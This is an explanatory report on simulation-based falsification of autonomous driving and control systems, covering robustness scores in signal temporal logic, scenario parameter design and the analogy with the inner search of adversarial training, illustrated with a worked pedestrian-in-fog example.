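# Simulation-based falsification of autonomous systems: searching scenario parameters for failures, and how this compares with the inner step of adversarial training

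## What falsification is and which problem it shares with adversarial training

Simulation-based falsification tests autonomous systems, such as self-driving cars and aircraft controllers, by searching for circumstances in which they fail. A program runs the system in a simulator and checks the run against a precise requirement. If the system passes, the program changes the circumstances, for example by thickening the fog or having a pedestrian step out half a second later, and runs it again. A single failure refutes, or falsifies, the claim that the system always meets the requirement. Much of the field's work goes into search methods that find a failure in few runs.

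Adversarial training is a machine learning method that trains a model, typically an image classifier, on slightly altered inputs. Before the model learns from each training example, an algorithm searches for the permitted alteration that makes the model err as badly as possible. This search is the inner step of adversarial training, and it is mathematically close to falsification.

### Why developers look for failures in simulation

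Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) note in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* that real-world tests can be too dangerous while a system is still in development. (Cyber-physical systems are those in which software and physical machinery interact over time, such as robots, cars and aircraft.) By the time a system is mature, its failures may be so rare that test drivers could cover a great distance without encountering one. In a simulator, testers can directly set up difficult conditions, such as fog and a badly parked van, without putting anyone at risk.

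Formal verification gives a stronger guarantee than any number of tests because it either finds a failure or proves mathematically that the system meets its requirement in every permitted situation. To do this, it has to cover every possible execution, which is often infeasible for large systems. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (Elimelech, Lahijanian et al., 2024) adds that whether a system can ever reach an unsafe state is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can answer the question for every system. Formal verification therefore works for relatively simple systems or systems under special constraints.

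Learned components make verification harder. A controller trained by trial and error or from demonstrations generally comes with no guarantee about how it will behave in unusual cases. Engineers can verify some properties of small neural networks by analysing the weights, but Corso and colleagues judged networks with millions or billions of parameters too large for such techniques. Verification has advanced since then, yet Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, still attribute its limited reach to complexity, the ad hoc nature of practical engineering and undecidability. Elimelech and colleagues point out that a proof about the network alone would not be enough anyway, because the requirement concerns the whole vehicle.

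Autonomous systems can have too many possible inputs to test exhaustively. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, studied an emergency braking system that views the road through a camera. A colour image of 1000 by 600 pixels can take $256^{1{,}800{,}000}$ different values, and the system receives a stream of them. Falsification tries to find failures in such a space quickly, without covering all of it. Corso, the survey's first author, writes in a post for the Stanford AI Lab that testers give up formal guarantees in exchange for methods that scale to real systems.

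### A car, a van and a pedestrian

Suppose a car is driving at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a point where a pedestrian is about to cross. The pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van when the car is $g$ metres from the crossing point, and is in the car's path from 0.8 s to 2.4 s after stepping out. Fog of density $w$, between 0 and 1, limits sight to $60 - 45w$ metres, or 60 m in clear air and 15 m in the thickest fog. Once the pedestrian is out and within sight, the car reacts in 0.5 s and then brakes at 7 m/s². It travels 7.5 m while reacting and 16.1 m while braking, so it needs 23.6 m to stop.

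The car, with its sensing and braking, is the *system under test*, meaning the one whose failures the tester seeks. The numbers $w$ and $g$ are the *scenario parameters*, which together fix one simulated situation. The *specification* is a requirement precise enough for a program to decide whether a run breaks it. Here, the car must never reach the crossing point while the pedestrian is in its path. (The car counts as a point, which keeps the arithmetic short.) A *counterexample* is a setting of $w$ and $g$ whose simulation breaks the specification.

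| Fog $w$ | Gap $g$ | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 m | The car detects the pedestrian at 30 m and stops 6.4 m short | Meets the specification |
| 0 | 20 m | The car reaches the crossing point after 1.6 s, still at 7.1 m/s | Counterexample |
| 0 | 10 m | The car passes the crossing point after 0.7 s, before the pedestrian is in its path | Meets the specification |
| 1 | 30 m | The car detects the pedestrian at 15 m and reaches the crossing point after 2.1 s, at 11.0 m/s | Counterexample |

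A shorter gap can be safer, as in the third row, where the car is already past, though a real car might still collide because it has a length. In clear air, the counterexamples fill a band of gaps from 11.7 to 23.4 m. Fog changes none of these results until $w$ passes 0.81, where the sighting distance drops below the stopping distance. The band then widens, reaching up to 34.8 m in the thickest fog.

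The simulation runs in a *closed loop*, meaning that the system's actions change what it senses next. When the car brakes, the next camera frame shows the pedestrian from a different distance, and the next decision depends on that frame. Testing a classifier on a folder of photographs involves no such loop. Elimelech and colleagues point out that nobody can choose a realistic stream of camera images in advance, because the stream depends on where the car goes. They propose searching over environments, which are descriptions of everything outside the system that can affect the run, and letting the simulator generate the images.

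A tester treats the system as a *black box* when the search uses only the inputs and outputs of completed runs. The pedestrian example is not a black box to a reader who has the formulas and can work through them by hand. The internals of a real driving system may be secret, or they may be open but too complex to reason about, and Corso and colleagues count both cases as black boxes. In a grey box, the internals are partly known. For example, the tester knows which part of the system is the image classifier and can examine that part separately.

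### The problem in symbols

Write $x$ for the scenario parameters, $f(x)$ for the run that the simulator produces from them, and $\psi$ for the set of all runs that meet the specification. Falsification, as Corso and colleagues define it, is the task of finding

$$x \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x) \notin \psi .$$

Their $x$ is a sequence of disturbances, such as sensor noise or the movements of other drivers, that an adversary feeds into the environment during the run. Scenario parameters are the special case in which the tester fixes everything before the run begins.

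The definition suits requirements of the form "this bad thing never happens", since a single run in which it happens is a counterexample. A requirement that something good eventually happens is harder to refute, because a car that has not arrived yet may still arrive. Adding a deadline solves this problem, as in the survey's example of a vehicle that must come within 10 feet of its goal at some point in the next 100 seconds, which a 100-second run can violate.

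The formula gives the tester no hint where to look. Random picking works well enough when counterexamples are common, and it can be hopeless when they are rare. Testers therefore usually define a cost $c(x)$, a number that a program computes from the run and that falls as the run comes closer to failure. They then solve

$$\min_{x} \; c(x), \qquad \text{where } c(x) \ge \epsilon \text{ exactly when } f(x) \in \psi .$$

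The number $\epsilon$ is a safety threshold. Any $x$ with $c(x) < \epsilon$ is a counterexample, so the search can stop there without reaching the minimum. When the requirement is to avoid a collision, a common cost is the smallest distance between the vehicles during the run. When the requirement is written in a formal language, the cost is usually a robustness score, which measures how far the run was from breaking the requirement and is negative if the run breaks it. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues state the problem in this form, with zero as the threshold. Every evaluation of $c$ takes a full simulation, so they judge a search method by the number of simulations it runs before its first counterexample.

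Corso and colleagues describe two tasks related to falsification, both of which require a probability model $p(x)$ of how often each situation occurs. In *most-likely failure analysis*, the tester looks for the counterexample with the highest $p(x)$. In *failure probability estimation*, the tester computes how likely a failure is when situations arise according to $p(x)$, which matters for certification. Falsification doesn't use $p$, so it treats a collision in a fog that comes once in ten years the same as a collision on an ordinary day, and someone has to decide afterwards how much each one matters.

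### From control engineering to driving

Falsification grew out of the testing of control systems. *Hybrid Systems* (Plaku, Kavraki and Vardi, 2007) used robot path-planning algorithms to search for runs that expose faults in systems that combine continuous motion with discrete switching, such as a vehicle with a gearbox. *Falsification of LTL Safety Properties in Hybrid Systems* (Plaku, Kavraki and Vardi, 2009) extended the approach to requirements in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. *Probabilistic Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Abbas, Fainekos and colleagues, 2011) used robustness scores to guide the search towards runs with ever smaller margins, and reported that this falsified requirements more consistently than uniform random sampling.

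For a long time, the systems in this literature had simple sensing. Elimelech and colleagues list adaptive cruise control, a fuel controller and an insulin pump among the typical cases, and each takes only a few numbers as input. Cameras and neural networks make sensing more complex, and the 2017 work by Dreossi and colleagues on emergency braking was an early attempt to deal with both. They believed they were the first to falsify temporal-logic requirements of closed-loop systems with learned components. Their requirement was that the car always stay more than 5 m from the obstacle ahead.

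To avoid searching all possible images, they first ran the search with two imaginary classifiers in place of the real one, one always right and one always wrong. The real classifier's mistakes can matter in cases where the system passes with the first and fails with the second. They examined the neural network only in those cases, then checked whether the mistakes they found led to a violation by the whole system.

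The same analysis applies to the pedestrian example. If the detector always fails, the car never brakes, and it hits the pedestrian whenever it arrives between 0.8 s and 2.4 s, which corresponds to gaps from 12 to 36 m. If the detector works perfectly, even in fog, the car hits the pedestrian for gaps from 11.7 to 23.4 m. So a perfect detector prevents a collision only for gaps between 23.4 and 36 m. Between 11.7 and 12 m it causes one, because braking delays the car just enough to hit a pedestrian it would otherwise have passed.

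By the time of the 2020 survey, driving had become one of the two main applications, along with aircraft. Corso and colleagues describe tests in which the car follows a lane, changes lanes, keeps its distance in a column of vehicles, or drives through an intersection or crosswalk. The pedestrian example is a simplified version of the crosswalk test. Researchers are still working on the search itself. The field holds a yearly competition between tools, and the *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026) presented the latest results in July. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues have begun to search with a large language model, which proposes the next input to simulate.

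### The same problem inside adversarial training

While falsification was reaching neural networks, machine-learning researchers were busy with adversarial examples, inputs with small and often imperceptible changes that make a trained network misclassify them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned the defence against them into one optimization problem. Let $\theta$ be the network's weights, $z$ an input such as an image, $y$ its correct label, and $L$ the loss, a number that is large when the network is badly wrong about the label. The trainer solves

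$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(z,y)\sim \mathcal{D}} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} \; L(\theta,\, z+\delta,\, y) \Big].$$

For each example, the inner maximization finds the change $\delta$ that raises the loss most, within a *perturbation set* $S$ of changes that the attacker may make. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages this worst loss over the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to reduce that average. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) describes adversarial training as the de facto standard. One of the perturbation sets it uses allows each colour value of each pixel to change by at most 8/255 of its range.

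For fixed weights and a single image, the inner maximization of adversarial training is a falsification problem. The network is the system under test, $\delta$ replaces the scenario parameters, and the specification requires the correct label. Maximizing $L$ is the same as minimizing $-L$, so $-L$ is the falsification objective. Both searches look for the worst case in a bounded set. In adversarial training this is the perturbation set, and in scenario falsification it might be all fog levels from 0 to 1 and all gaps within a range the tester picks.

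Falsification and adversarial training use their searches differently. In falsification the system stays fixed for the whole search, and one counterexample is enough to end it, after which engineers can study the failure. In adversarial training the weights change with every update, so a perturbation that was the worst earlier may now be harmless, and the algorithm has to search again each time it returns to an image. It also continues past the first misclassification, because the aim is to train on the perturbation with the highest loss. Rebuffi and colleagues took 10 search steps per image on each of 400 passes through the data, or 4,000 steps for every image, so it matters a lot how much compute the *inner solver*, the procedure that does this search, uses.

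The sets also differ in kind. Mądry and colleagues want $S$ to contain only images that look alike to a person, so the correct label is the same throughout the set, and each training image has its own set. Scenario parameters cover one large space in which the right behaviour varies. For example, the car has to brake for a gap of 30 m in clear air but could drive on at 50 m. The scenario space in the pedestrian example has only two dimensions, whereas a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values to alter.

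Adversarial training can search so many dimensions because the trainer can compute the gradient of the loss, the direction in which a small change to the image raises it fastest. The usual inner solver, projected gradient descent, starts at a random point in $S$, takes steps that follow the sign of the gradient, and moves back into $S$ whenever a step leaves it. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found similar final losses. That suggests the starting point hardly matters, though they note that isolated points with much higher loss could exist. A tester with a black-box simulator has no gradient to follow and no similar evidence about starting points.

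Falsification and adversarial training also differ in what counts as a failure. *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* (Dreossi, Jha and Seshia, 2018) criticized research on adversarial examples for treating all misclassifications alike. It tested a network on synthetic road scenes, moving another vehicle nearer, farther and sideways and changing the brightness. In one misclassified image, the vehicle was too far away to be a hazard. In another, it was slightly on the wrong side of the road and close enough to threaten the braking system's safe distance. The paper called its results preliminary, and two images are too few to show how often each kind of mistake occurs, but the distinction applies to any system in which a classifier is only one part. Adversarial training that minimizes the loss on labels tries to correct both mistakes, while a falsifier with a specification for the whole car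 reports only the second, and only if the simulated run ends in a violation.

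## Turning a requirement into a score the search can follow

To distinguish dangerous mistakes from harmless ones, a falsifier needs a specification that a program can check. To find dangerous mistakes quickly, it also needs a score to minimize. Researchers usually get both from a formula in *signal temporal logic* (STL), a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time, such as speed or distance. From the formula and the recorded run, a program computes the score, called robustness. This is different from adversarial robustness, which is how well a learned model performs under the worst allowed change to its input.

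### From a sentence to a formula

The simplest STL formulas are comparisons, such as $v < 120$ for a speed $v$. *And*, *or*, *not* and *implies* combine them, and temporal operators specify when a condition must hold. *Always*, written $\square_{[a,b]}$, requires the condition to hold at every moment between $a$ and $b$ seconds from now. *Eventually*, written $\Diamond_{[a,b]}$, requires it to hold at least once in that window.

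The ARCH competition between falsification tools publishes its requirements in this form. Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026) list them in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*. One system under test is a simulated car with an automatic gearbox, for which the tool chooses the throttle and brake signals. Its first requirement is

$$\text{AT1:}\quad \square_{[0,20]}\,(v < 120),$$

so the speed must stay below 120 throughout the first 20 s. To falsify AT1, a tool has to find a throttle and brake sequence that gets the car to 120 in time.

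Operators can be nested. Another benchmark simulates five cars following one another at positions $y_1$ to $y_5$, and its requirement CC2 is $\square_{[0,70]}\Diamond_{[0,30]}(y_5 - y_4 \ge 15)$. Starting from any moment in the first 70 s, the gap between the fourth and fifth cars must reach at least 15 within the next 30 s. The gap can be smaller than 15 for a while, which a plain *always* would forbid.

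Many requirements have an "if" part. For engine speed $\omega$ in revolutions per minute,

$$\text{AT6a:}\quad \big(\square_{[0,30]}\,\omega < 3000\big) \rightarrow \big(\square_{[0,4]}\, v < 35\big).$$

AT6a requires that if the engine stays below 3000 rpm for 30 s, the road speed stays below 35 for the first 4 s. Any run in which the engine passes 3000 rpm in that time meets AT6a, whatever the road speed. Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019) write in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* that most industrial specifications have a similar form, in which a trigger must always lead to a countermeasure.

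Driving rules can also be met without being tested. *STADA* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule that if a car starts a safe distance behind a bicycle and later gets in front of it, the car must keep a safe distance until it is ahead. A car that never overtakes meets this rule automatically, and Saha and colleagues consider such tests of little value. Their tool therefore works out the different ways the "if" part can come true, then sets up a starting scene and routes for each one. They report more than twice the coverage of the best existing method on their finest-grained measure, which counts the variety of relevant situations, not the failures found in them.

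### Computing the score

Fainekos and Pappas (2009) defined the score for metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL, in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*. A program scores the smallest parts of the formula first and works outwards. The notation $\rho(\varphi, t)$ means the score of formula $\varphi$ at time $t$.

| Formula | Score at time $t$ |
|---|---|
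| $x < c$ | $c - x(t)$, the margin to the limit |
| not $\varphi$ | $-\rho(\varphi, t)$ |
| $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$ | the smaller of the two scores |
| $\varphi_1$ or $\varphi_2$ | the larger of the two scores |
| $\varphi_1$ implies $\varphi_2$ | the larger of $-\rho(\varphi_1, t)$ and $\rho(\varphi_2, t)$ |
| $\square_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ | the smallest score of $\varphi$ from $t+a$ to $t+b$ |
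| $\Diamond_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ | the largest score of $\varphi$ from $t+a$ to $t+b$ |

The rule for *implies* follows from the others, because "A implies B" means "not A, or B". The score of the whole run is the score at time 0.

Suppose the gearbox car has speeds of 0, 62, 98, 113 and 109 at 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 s. The margins to 120 are 120, 58, 22, 7 and 11, and the run's score under AT1 is the smallest of these, 7. If the car had reached 124 at 15 s, the score would be −4 and the run would be a counterexample. Under the requirement "the speed exceeds 100 at some point in the first 20 s", the original run would score 13, the largest value of $v - 100$.

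Fainekos and Pappas proved that the sign of the score always correctly shows whether the run meets the requirement, except that a score of exactly zero is inconclusive because the run lies on the boundary. The size of the score is a guaranteed margin, so any other speed trace that stays within 7 of this one at every moment also stays below 120.

The guarantee covers only the moments the program checks, and a car can easily gain more than 7 between samples 5 s apart. Fainekos and Pappas showed that the result also holds for the continuous run if the signal cannot change by more than the score between samples and the samples meet additional conditions on how they fit the time windows. The ARCH models sample every 0.01 s, so a signal has little time to change between samples.

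The score can also understate how safe a run is. For example, suppose a signal stays at 0 and must always lie between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. Together the two ranges cover everything from −2 to 2, so the signal could shift by almost 2 without breaking the requirement. The score is only 1, because the program measures the margin to each range separately and takes the larger. In a more extreme example from the same paper, the signal must always be at least 0 or at most 0. No signal can break that requirement, yet the constant signal at 0 scores 0. A search guided by this score would treat the run as close to failure and could spend its whole budget there. For formulas that contain only *and* and *always*, such as AT1, the score of a run that meets the specification equals the true distance to violation.

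### When the units decide

AT6a contains an *implies*, so its score is the larger of two terms:

$$\rho = \max\Big(\max_{0 \le t \le 30} \omega(t) - 3000,\;\; 35 - \max_{0 \le t \le 4} v(t)\Big).$$

The engine term is in revolutions per minute and the speed term is in units of road speed. The table shows scores for four invented runs, first with engine speed in revolutions per minute and then in revolutions per second.

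| Peak engine speed | Peak road speed, first 4 s | Engine term | Speed term | Score (rpm) | Score (revolutions per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2990 rpm | 20 | −10 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 3010 rpm | 36 | 10 | −1 | 10 | 0.17 |
| 3500 rpm | 36 | 500 | −1 | 500 | 8.3 |
| 2000 rpm | 5 | −1000 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The first two runs score almost the same, 15 and 10, but the second already breaks the road speed limit and would be a counterexample if its peak engine speed were 0.3% lower. The first would have to gain 15 in road speed within 4 s with almost no extra engine speed. The problem is worse in the last two rows, where a search using the score in rpm would move away from the run at 3500 rpm and towards a car that is barely moving. Changing the unit to revolutions per second reverses the order of those two runs.

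When a requirement combines signals measured on different scales, the larger margin can hide the smaller one. Zhang and colleagues call this the *scale problem*. Their example requires a speed above 20 whenever the engine runs above 4000 rpm. The engine margin can reach thousands while the speed margin stays in the tens. Measuring the engine in revolutions per hour would raise the limit to 240,000 and make the effect stronger. They add that replacing the maximum and minimum with sums and products does not help.

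AT6a is easy to falsify. In the 2026 competition, uniform random sampling, which ignores the score, falsified it in all ten trials. When counterexamples are rare, however, a search depends on the score, and testers have several ways to improve it.

The simplest remedy is to normalize each margin, dividing it by a typical size of its signal. If the engine margin is divided by 3000 and the speed margin by 35, the four runs score 0.43, 0.003, 0.17 and 0.86, and the nearly failing run stands out. Corso and colleagues point out that normalization requires the range of each signal, which testers may not know in advance. Dividing by the limit, as in this example, is impossible when the limit is zero, as in the competition's requirement that an F-16 keep its altitude above 0.

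Smooth approximations address a different weakness. A minimum depends on a single moment of the run, so a change anywhere else leaves the score as it was, and the score can bend sharply when the critical moment shifts. A common substitute for the minimum of margins $m_1, \dots, m_n$ is

$$-\frac{1}{k}\ln\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-k m_i},$$

which every margin influences, and which approaches the true minimum as $k$ grows. For the speed trace above, whose exact score is 7, it gives 6.98 at $k = 1$, 0.58 at $k = 0.1$ and −10.3 at $k = 0.05$. The last value would report a violation in a run that has none, so a tester who searches with a smooth score has to confirm any counterexample with the exact one. Smoothing doesn't solve the scale problem, since a margin in the thousands dominates a smooth maximum as well.

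Zhang and colleagues' algorithm picks one part of the formula at a time and tries to lower the score of that part alone. It chooses the part with a method for the *multi-armed bandit* problem, in which a gambler has to find out by playing which of several slot machines pays best. Each part of the formula is a machine, and its reward is the fraction by which the search has so far reduced that part's score. This fraction has no units, so the algorithm can choose between parts without comparing their margins.

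A run violates a requirement containing *or* only when it breaks both halves at the same moment. The algorithm therefore scores each half only at moments when the run already breaks the other half. In the example with 4000 rpm, it would measure the speed margin only while the engine is above 4000 rpm, so a negative margin means the run violates the whole requirement. Zhang and colleagues report that a change of units made almost no difference to their method, and that it outperformed Breach, an established falsification tool. Their method relies on each half being easy to break separately, because otherwise there are few moments to score.

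That algorithm handles formulas with one *always* around two parts, a form that AT6a does not have. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2021) extended the idea in *Effective Hybrid System Falsification Using Monte Carlo Tree Search Guided by QB-Robustness*, the paper behind the competition tool ForeSee. As Khandait and colleagues describe it, ForeSee treats the formula as a tree, searches for a promising path down its branches and then lowers the score at the end of that path. It uses true-or-false checks along the path, so it never compares an engine margin with a speed margin. On AT6a, such a path could keep the road speed limit as a true-or-false condition and lower only the engine speed, which is the change required in the run at 3010 rpm.

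CRLFal, a newcomer to the 2026 competition, uses reinforcement learning, a form of learning by trial and reward, to choose the inputs step by step. It gets a reward after each step, whereas an ordinary score arrives only after the run has ended. The reward is a monitor's estimate, based on the run so far, of how much the current behaviour contributes to a violation. The learner can then connect a reward with the input that led to it.

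ATheNA, also a competition tool, lets engineers write their own term and minimizes a weighted average of that term and the automatic score. For AT1, the hand-written term favours a high throttle over the first 17 s and little braking over the first 25 s, and the automatic score has a weight of 0.4. For AT6a, the term favours an average throttle near 45%, presumably because full throttle would push the engine past 3000 rpm. Such terms can help a lot, but they require knowledge of the system. ATheNA's team wrote theirs by reverse-engineering the models, which a tester with a true black box can't do. The sign of the average also doesn't show whether a run broke the specification, so that has to be checked with the automatic score alone.

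The team gave the automatic score zero weight on two requirements about gears. One of them, AT5₁, requires the car to stay in first gear for 2.5 s after shifting into it. The standard score measures how far a value is from its limit, but a car is either in first gear or not. A car that leaves first gear after 2.6 s therefore comes close to a violation but scores the same as one that stays for 20 s. This may explain the zero weight, but the team gave the automatic score weights of 0.5 and 0.4 on the matching requirements for second and third gear. Zhang and colleagues mention another kind of score, based on time, which can measure how long before a deadline the required event occurs.

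### Scoring the pedestrian example

The pedestrian example suits a score based on time. A car that reaches the crossing point $t$ seconds after the pedestrian steps out meets the specification if $t$ is below 0.8 or above 2.4. An *or* takes the larger margin, so the score is

$$\rho = \max(0.8 - t,\; t - 2.4).$$

A car that stops short never arrives, so its arrival time and margin are infinite. The score needs a finite value instead, here 1.

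| Gap $g$ | Fog $w$ | What happens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0 | Arrives after 0.67 s, before the pedestrian | +0.13 |
| 20 m | 0 | Arrives after 1.63 s | −0.77 |
| 30 m | 0 | Stops short | 1 |
| 30 m | 0.9 | Arrives after 2.26 s | −0.14 |
| 40 m | 0.9 | Arrives after 2.93 s, behind the pedestrian | +0.53 |

At $w = 0.9$ the car sees only 19.5 m ahead, less than the 23.6 m it needs to stop. Between the last two rows, the score falls as the gap shrinks, so a search that starts at 40 m and follows the score down will reach a counterexample.

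The third row is different. Wherever the gap is above 23.6 m and the fog is below 0.81, the car stops in time and scores exactly 1. A search that starts on this plateau can change the gap by a metre or thicken the fog a little and still get the same score, so it learns nothing about where the failures are. A search can even leave a better place for the plateau. In the thickest fog, a car with a gap of 60 m drives through 1.68 s behind the pedestrian and scores 1.68. The search will prefer the plateau to this run because the plateau's score is lower.

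The plateau comes from the choice of score, so a tester can remove it. A car that stops could score 1 plus some fraction of the distance by which it stops short. That distance is the smaller of the gap and the sighting distance, minus 23.6 m, so at every point either a shorter gap or thicker fog would lower the score. But the new term is in metres and the old one in seconds, so the tester has to decide how many metres count as a second, which is a smaller version of the earlier scale problem.

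### The same trade in adversarial training

The inner solver of adversarial training has the same difficulty, because a classifier gets the label either right or wrong. A tiny change to a few pixels usually leaves the label as it was, so the number of errors has no slope to follow. Trainers replace it with the *cross-entropy* loss, $L = -\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. The loss grows smoothly as this probability falls, just as a robustness score shrinks when a run gets closer to violating the requirement.

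Unlike the robustness score, the cross-entropy loss has no fixed value that separates success from failure when there are more than two labels. Suppose a network chooses among ten labels. It gives one altered image a probability of 0.40 for the correct label and 0.45 for a wrong one, so it misclassifies the image with a loss of 0.92. It gives another 0.35 for the correct label and about 0.07 for each of the other nine, so it classifies that image correctly but with a higher loss of 1.05. An inner solver that keeps the image with the highest loss would keep the second and discard the misclassified one. This may matter little for training, since the outer step reduces the same loss, but a tester using the same rule would miss the failure.

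Cross-entropy also has a flat region, where the network is almost certain of the correct label and both the loss and its gradient are close to zero. Projected gradient descent still works when the gradient is small because it uses only the sign, but it has no direction to follow if floating-point rounding makes the gradient exactly zero.

### Several rules in order of importance

Driving involves many requirements, and sometimes a car can't meet them all. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) opens with a Waymo car that swerved into the next lane when a scooter rider fell onto the road in front of it, breaking a lane rule to obey a collision rule. The benchmark formalizes 19 driving rules, from avoiding collisions with pedestrians and cyclists to limiting jerk for passenger comfort.

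Each rule has a violation score that is positive when the car breaks the rule, the reverse of the robustness convention. Chang and colleagues extended the standard score for several rules. For the rule that the car must stay within the drivable area, the natural measure is how much of the car lies outside it. This stops growing once the whole car has left the road, so they added the squared distance to the road. Their collision score is based on kinetic energy, which separates a bump from a crash but doesn't detect near misses. Separate rules on clearance and time to collision cover those.

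To combine the rules, Chang and colleagues rank them in a *rulebook*. A rule with $m$ less important rules below it gets a weight of $2^m$, and the *error value* of a run is the sum of the weights of all the rules it breaks. In their small example, four rules have weights of 8, 4, 1 and 1, so a run that breaks the top rule and one of the bottom rules scores 9. Breaking the top rule adds 8, more than breaking the other three together, so no number of minor violations can outweigh a collision. An ordinary weighted sum, which several driving benchmarks use, guarantees this only if someone picks the weights carefully. However, the error value records only which rules a run broke, not how badly, so it also has plateaus. A car that exceeds the speed limit by 1 km/h gets the same value as one that exceeds it by 50 km/h, if they break no other rules.

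Chang and colleagues tested their ranking on 92 driving scenarios in which annotators had compared pairs of possible trajectories and picked the better one. The rulebook agreed with the annotators' overall choice in 80.9% of pairs. A random forest, a standard machine learning model, reached 82.3% after training on such choices. The median annotator agrees with the overall choice only about 84% of the time, which leaves little room for improvement. Agreement rose to 86% when they set the order of the rules separately for each scenario, but they chose the order that best fitted the annotators' answers.

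The results also depended on how a rule was worded. When the rule about the correct side of the road checked only the centre of the car instead of its whole outline, the rulebook's preference changed in 69 pairs and agreement fell by about two percentage points.

They then ran falsification on 227 scenarios with two simple driving programs, one that follows a given path and one that had learned to drive by reinforcement learning. Between 77% and 99% of the simulated runs broke at least one rule, depending on the program and the type of scenario. With this many rules, a counterexample is unsurprising, and it matters more which rules the run broke. In one scenario, the car drives straight through an intersection while an oncoming car turns left across its path. One run ended in a collision. In another, the car swerved out of the way and broke the rules on lane keeping, the correct side of the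 road and the drivable area. Testing a single specification against collisions would have found only the first run. Each run broke three rules, so a score that only counted broken rules would have rated them equally.

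## Choosing which parameters to search, and over what ranges

A search can only find failures in the situations the tester lets it explore. The tester picks a type of situation, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, and then the parameters that vary in it. Each parameter needs a range, and some need conditions that tie them to others. Where someone has measured how often different values occur, the tester can also add probabilities. A careless choice at any of these steps can hide a real failure or produce collisions from which the tester learns little about the car.

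### Four levels of description

Engineers describe scenarios at up to four levels of detail, three of which Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018) defined in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*. A *functional* scenario describes the situation in ordinary language, so that experts can discuss its hazards. A *logical* scenario turns the description into parameters with ranges. A *concrete* scenario gives every parameter a single value, so a simulator can run it.

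The *abstract* scenario was added later, between functional and logical. It states the situation as formal conditions that a program can check, without listing parameters. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2025) dates its first definition to 2021. All four levels are still in use, for example in *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (2026), which extracts scenarios from recorded driving.

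| Level | The pedestrian example |
|---|---|
| Functional | In fog, a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van in front of an approaching car |
| Abstract | At the start, the van hides the pedestrian from the car. Later, the pedestrian enters the car's lane while the car is still approaching |
| Logical | Car speed 15 m/s, fog $w$ from 0 to 1, gap $g$ from 5 to 60 m |
| Concrete | Car speed 15 m/s, $w = 1$, $g = 30$ m |

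The logical scenario is the space that a falsifier searches, and a counterexample is a concrete scenario within it.

Menzel and colleagues allow a logical scenario to include a probability distribution for each parameter as well as a range. It can also include conditions between parameters, for example that an overtaking vehicle must be faster than the one it overtakes, and correlations, such as the one between lane width and curve radius. If the car's speed varied in the pedestrian example, it would need a similar link to the fog, because drivers slow down when they can't see far. According to Neurohr and colleagues, however, practitioners overlooked such conditions, so the standard file format for scenarios, OpenSCENARIO XML, does not include them.

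Neurohr and colleagues also found that people use "concrete scenario" for both the settings before a run and the finished run. In a closed loop, the same settings can lead to very different runs. Suppose the pedestrian steps out 4 s after the start. If the car drives more cautiously than the tester expected, the pedestrian has crossed before the car arrives, and the run doesn't test whether the car can avoid a pedestrian. Rong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario Orchestration for Closed-loop Policy Evaluation of Autonomous Driving*, call this *closed-loop drift*. The pedestrian example used in this report avoids most of it, because the pedestrian steps out when the car is $g$ metres away instead of at a fixed time.

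Rong and colleagues' remedy is a controller that adjusts the speeds and routes of the other vehicles throughout the run. They tested it with two simple rule-based drivers on six types of scenario, and it produced the intended interaction in three out of three cases for every type. A tool that runs scripts with preset triggers averaged between one and three out of three, depending on the type. Rong and colleagues also check that the interaction took place before they judge the driving, so that a car does not pass a test in which the interaction never occurred.

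### How many numbers the search has to choose

The pedestrian example is a two-dimensional search over fog and gap, and adding the van's position along the kerb would make it three-dimensional. Signals that change over time need far more numbers. AT1 requires the gearbox car to keep its speed below 120 for 20 s, and to falsify it a tool has to choose a throttle signal and a brake signal. Choosing a separate value for each signal every 0.01 s takes 4,000 numbers.

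Testers shorten this list with *control points*. They choose the value of the signal at a few moments $t_1, t_2, \dots$ and let a formula fill in the rest. With straight lines between the points, the signal from $t_i$ to $t_{i+1}$ is

$$u(t) = u_i + (u_{i+1} - u_i)\,\frac{t - t_i}{t_{i+1} - t_i}.$$

Placing control points at 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 s reduces the two signals to 10 numbers, but the search cannot include signals that change faster than the points allow, such as a one-second tap on the brake.

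A search that sets the steering and acceleration of each of five cars at every one of 80 time steps has to choose 5 × 80 × 2 = 800 numbers. Holding each control constant for ten steps at a time reduces this to 80.

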